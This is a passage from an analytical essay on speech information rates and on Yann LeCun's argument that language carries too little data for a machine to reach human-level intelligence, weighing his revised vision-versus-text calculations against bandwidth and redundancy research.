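The later work by Coupé and colleagues on natural speech is better suited to testing the trade-off. It covers 273 speakers of 36 languages, most of them small or endangered, and about 27 hours of speech with the pauses removed. The trade-off appeared for both syllables and morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un-" and "-ed". The morpheme result is useful because morphemes are closer to meaning than syllables are. The trade-off was stronger among younger speakers.

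People spoke faster in passages with higher surprisal, which seems to go against a constant rate, since one would expect them to slow down. This may be partly an artefact of adding up the surprisal of all the words in a passage. Passages with more words scored higher, and more words in the same time also means more syllables per second. The researchers also used GPT-2 to calculate surprisal from English translations, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the original speech from the translator's habits.

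A comparison of several languages in bits per second, with a long context for each, is still missing. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) covers part of this for written text. It reports how well a model predicts Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean as the model reads more of the text. The model's loss starts at 8 bits per byte, the rate for random data, and falls to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes.

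Those numbers cannot rank the languages by density, because a character takes one byte of computer storage in English, two in Arabic and three in the other four languages. They also include no timing. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points to research in which differences in surprisal between languages shrank substantially once researchers allowed for how text is encoded and divided into tokens. A fair comparison would also need models that are equally good in every language. Otherwise a language with little training text would look more informative simply because the model predicted it badly.

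### Second-language speakers

The rate depends on who is talking, even within one language. The readers in the 2019 study were native speakers, according to CNRS. Also in 2019, Bradlow found that people speaking English as a second language spoke more slowly than native speakers and used more syllables for the same text. Her later study, *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*, extended the comparison to French and Spanish. It included 98 second-language speakers of English, 47 of French and 23 of Spanish. Software counted the syllables from peaks in loudness.

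Second-language speakers generally swallowed fewer syllables than native speakers, and the syllables they produced also lasted longer. Bradlow defined density as 1 divided by the number of audible syllables, n, in a reading of the text. Multiplying by the speech rate gives

information rate = (1/n) × (n/t) = 1/t

where t is the speaking time without pauses. The information rate is therefore lower simply because second-language speakers take longer to say the same thing. It is a relative measure, not a figure in bits. The real gap is probably larger, since people tend to pause more in a second language.

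Second-language speakers thus combine low density with slow speech, so low density does not automatically come with faster speech. According to Bradlow, native speakers have learned from long experience which sounds a listener can predict, and they shorten those. People who learned the language later, often from dictionary pronunciations, know less about which sounds to shorten. Most participants whose level was known were at least intermediate, and beginners would probably have spoken even more slowly.

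## LeCun's comparison of language with vision

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta's research lab, now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds AI systems around world models. A world model is an internal model of how a situation will change, in particular after an action. LeCun doubts that a machine can acquire one by predicting words. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called language low-bandwidth and said "there's just not enough information there".

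Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Language carries little data per second.
2. Vision carries far more.
3. Learning how the physical world works takes the richer data that vision and the other senses provide.
4. Human-level intelligence requires knowing how the physical world works.
5. So a machine that learns only from text will not reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun's figures for data rates and totals are good evidence that vision delivers data faster than language does, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine needs visual data.

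### The calculation and its revision

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, took a language model's training text to be 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A child, by comparison, is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and LeCun assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about 10 bytes per second:

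2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes per second × 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun gives this as 1.1 × 10¹⁵ and concludes that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than a language model.

In a seminar the next year, published as *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), he changed several of the inputs.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
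| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text (bytes) | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes per second per nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Visual data by age four (bytes) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual data divided by text | about 55 | about 1.2 |

The text total grew 4.5-fold and the visual total fell tenfold, which almost eliminated the child's lead. LeCun gives no reason on the slide for the lower nerve rate, but it is probably the better figure. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of information rates in the nervous system, puts the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. For two eyes that is up to 25 megabytes per second, close to LeCun's original 20, but it assumes that strong stimuli are driving every fibre hard, unlike in everyday vision. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an online post that checks some of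 LeCun's numbers, cites a lower estimate of 8.75 million bits per second per eye. For both eyes that is about 2 megabytes per second, the same as LeCun's revised rate.

LeCun kept the conclusion that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. He repeated the new calculation in *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, under a heading that says human-level AI requires real-world data. The comparison is still correct on his figures, but a text collection about 30 percent larger would reverse it.

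Near parity better supports a different argument, that if a child and a language model have taken in similar amounts of data, and the child understands the physical world better, then the kind of data (or the way of learning from it) must matter more than the amount.

### Adding the estimate of 39 bits per second

LeCun does not appear to have cited the estimate of 39 bits per second, but his own figures imply a rate for language. In the 2025 version of his comparison, a word averages 1.5 tokens, or 4.5 bytes, so reading at 250 words a minute amounts to about 19 bytes of raw data per second. The 2024 version gives about 11 bytes per second.

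Thirty-nine bits are 4.9 bytes. At LeCun's revised rate of 2 megabytes per second, vision is therefore faster than speech by a factor of

2,000,000 / 4.9 ≈ 400,000

If conversation carries 13 bits per second, vision is about 1.2 million times faster. Both comparisons overstate vision's advantage because they compare raw nerve data with the entropy of speech, which leaves out everything predictable. With raw data on both sides, vision is about 107,000 times faster than reading. Even if the nerve signal could be compressed a thousandfold without loss, vision would still deliver about 400 times as much per second as speech at 39 bits per second.

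Vision's advantage in speed is decisive for a child listening to a parent, but a language model learns from text that a great many people wrote in parallel, not from one speaker in real time. The low bandwidth of language limits how fast one person can take it in, but not how much of it a model can learn from. On the 2025 figures, a person would need about 83,000 times as long to read the training text as a four-year-old has been awake, which nearly cancels vision's advantage.

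### Does redundancy count?

LeCun's totals are raw data, and much raw data is repetition. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview* suggests that the information a child receives is probably orders of magnitude below the raw figure.

Text is compressible too, so a fair comparison discounts both text and vision. Zheng and Meister use 1 bit per character and five characters per word, which gives 5 bits per word where LeCun counts 36, so the training text shrinks about sevenfold. The signal in the optic nerves would then have to shrink more than about ninefold for the text to contain more information. The retina has already compressed the signal somewhat, since the light-sensitive cells can transmit at least ten times as much as the nerve. Still, a further ninefold reduction is easy to believe for a child who spends most days in the same few rooms, where the view hardly changes from one second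 to the next.

A good reply to this is that redundancy is useful to a learner. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own input, which is possible only where the input is partly predictable. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, its reappearance carries few bits for anyone who expects it. But a system that doesn't yet know that objects persist can learn it from this kind of regularity. *Redundancy reduction revisited*, a paper on how the brain represents its surroundings, similarly argues that hidden redundancy can be a source of important knowledge about the environment. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes a similar hope for his work on video, that a system that learns to predict what happens next will discover that the world is three-dimensional and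 that objects move independently.

So visual data can still be valuable when it is compressible, though not every byte is. An hour of looking at a blank wall, for example, is extremely redundant and teaches almost nothing.

LeCun's own method also discards much of the data he counts in his calculation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a camera panning across a room. A model may predict that there will be a wall and a light, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet, and he said that training models to predict every pixel has been "a complete failure". His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns both the known and missing parts of the input into abstract representations, then predicts the missing part's representation from the known part's. These representations can leave out unpredictable details. If this is the right way to learn, a good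 learner ignores a large share of the bytes that reach the eye. The number of bytes is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to learn, although a learner may still need to see a great deal to find out what it can ignore.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister give a more radical reason to doubt the visual total. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, yet people seem to think and act at only about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate this lower rate from the number of possibilities a person distinguishes in a given time. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 65 bits. A competitor who set a record for solving one blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds first, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A fast typist produces about 10 bits per second, and a champion at memorising playing cards takes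 in about 18.

Zheng and Meister estimate speech at 13 bits per second, based on a recommended narration speed, and argue that its pace matches that of perception and thought. On this view, language is not a narrow channel. If a child absorbed only 10 bits per second, 16,000 waking hours would amount to about 70 megabytes. A language model's training text would be more than 100,000 times larger, even after compression.

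The obvious objection is that the brain may learn from sights that nobody could report. Zheng and Meister reply with experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 360, and learning that restriction perfectly amounts to

log₂(360 / 40) ≈ 3 bits

They argue that other statistics of natural scenes are similarly simple, because they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

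This is a weak basis for a limit on everything a child learns by looking. The directions of edges are among the simplest things to learn from a scene, and knowing how doors, dogs and liquids behave must take far more than three bits. Zheng and Meister also accept that nobody can directly test whether the brain stores information faster than behaviour can reveal it.

It can take a lot of data to learn something small. Estimating a coin's bias with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 250,000 tosses, although the answer fits into ten bits. The rate of 10 bits per second is good evidence about how much people can deliberately take in and use, but it doesn't show how much sensory data a child or a machine needs in order to learn.

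Some of a child's knowledge may be innate. Zheng and Meister calculate that the genome could contribute at most 0.8 gigabytes to the design of the brain. LeCun leaves this out of his comparison. It is far less than his totals, but it could make learning much more efficient.

### Language as compressed experience

Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, put perhaps the most important objection to LeCun, which is that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more useful information than a byte of vision. "The glass fell off the table and broke" takes about 40 bytes. A video of the same event takes millions, and most of them describe the table, the floor and the light. Physics textbooks, repair manuals and accident reports also contain a great deal about how the physical world works.

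LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine. Someone who pictures a water bottle turning by 90 degrees, or plans how to build something out of wood, uses a mental model that has little to do with words. Later in the interview he gave a better answer, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview* quotes. He said that language can be brief because speakers and listeners share experience of the world, which language models lack. Readers understand the sentence about the glass because they already know how glass breaks and roughly what the floor will look like afterwards. In terms of compression, the text is a small file, and people need their experience of the world to decode it.

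This reply is serious but not conclusive. A model trained on millions of descriptions of things falling, spilling and breaking might learn much of the decoder from the patterns among them. How much it can learn is an empirical question, and the answer can't be inferred from the data rate of speech.

LeCun's evidence from infants and cats has a similar gap. It shows that a learner can acquire a good deal of physical knowledge without words, but not that a different kind of learner couldn't acquire it from words. Most babies haven't grasped at six months that unsupported objects fall, he says, but they have by ten months, and eight-month-olds will drop one toy after another from a highchair to see what happens, all before they can talk. Cats learn to plan complicated movements without ever having language.

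A child who has never seen anything still learns that objects fall and that things continue to exist when nobody is touching them. Sight therefore isn't necessary for this learning, which is a problem for any version of the argument that relies on vision specifically. LeCun's claim is about the senses in general. He told Fridman that touch has a "similar bandwidth" to vision and hearing a little less, but gave no calculation for either. He also accepts that a simulated environment could replace a physical one. The example of blind children leaves open whether language would be enough.

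Zheng and Meister also discuss blindness, in connection with implants meant to restore sight by feeding camera images into the retina. Companies have worked on these implants for decades, but all the patients remain legally blind. Zheng and Meister recommend a device that describes the surroundings aloud instead, because a person uses only a few bits per second of the visual information anyway. Such a device could well be useful, which suggests that a slow stream of words can convey much of what matters in a scene, at least to a listener who already knows what things like staircases are.

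### Learning from video

If machines need sensory data, training them on large amounts of it should help. One of the main tests of this idea so far is V-JEPA 2, a model that a team at Meta released in June 2025. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without labels or information about actions. It then identified movements in short clips with 77.3 percent accuracy and predicted what a person would do next better than earlier specialised systems.

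The team then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of actions. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, giving it an image of the goal and using its predictions to plan the arms' movements. The arms could pick up objects and put them in the right place without training for the specific task. This is decent evidence for LeCun's claim that a machine can learn by watching and then needs only a little experience of acting.

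The abstract makes no comparison with a text-only system, so the result is not evidence that text falls short. Nor does it suggest that AI systems have lacked enough visual data, because a million hours is more than 60 times what a four-year-old has been awake, and moving objects around a table is far less than a four-year-old can do. Internet video differs from a child's experience, since a child chooses where to look and can touch things. LeCun also says that self-supervised learning has proved much harder from video than from text. Both are reasonable explanations for the gap, but neither is about bandwidth.

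Brown University (2026) reported in April that AMI Labs, which is pursuing this approach, had raised more than $1 billion, and quoted LeCun calling the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Much of the work he presented in his lecture there predated the company, including V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, an image model from 2025. He also showed planning results from LeWorldModel, a newer JEPA world model. The larger aims, such as predictive models of jet engines, industrial processes and human cells, were still plans. LeCun listed clearing the dinner table and learning to drive in 20 hours as things AI could not yet do.

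### Mathematics and code

LeCun's list of things language models can't do has become shorter. In the 2024 Harvard lecture he said they were not good at reasoning, planning or mathematics. By April 2026 he was asking why AI could write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but not clean a house. AI has since gone well beyond competition problems.

LeCun treats mathematics and code as special because a computer can check whether a program runs correctly or a formal proof is valid, so a system can generate many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This is a fair explanation, and it fits his view that a learner needs some environment to test itself against, even an artificial one. But a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit per attempt. Systems that had already learned from text became very good at mathematics with the help of feedback that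 contains far less information than passes through the optic nerve. That counts against any general claim that advanced reasoning needs high-bandwidth sensory data. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that physical skills need such data, which LeCun now supports with the examples of housework and driving.

These successes are also not a clean test of learning from text alone. In the 2024 interview, LeCun said developers were already turning images into representations similar to text tokens and feeding them to language models during training. He dismissed these additions as "hacks", partly because the models had not learned from video. But if a model was trained on images, neither its successes nor its mistakes in dealing with the physical world can show whether text alone is enough. A proper test would use problems about how physical things behave to compare models that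 differ only in whether their training data included images and video.
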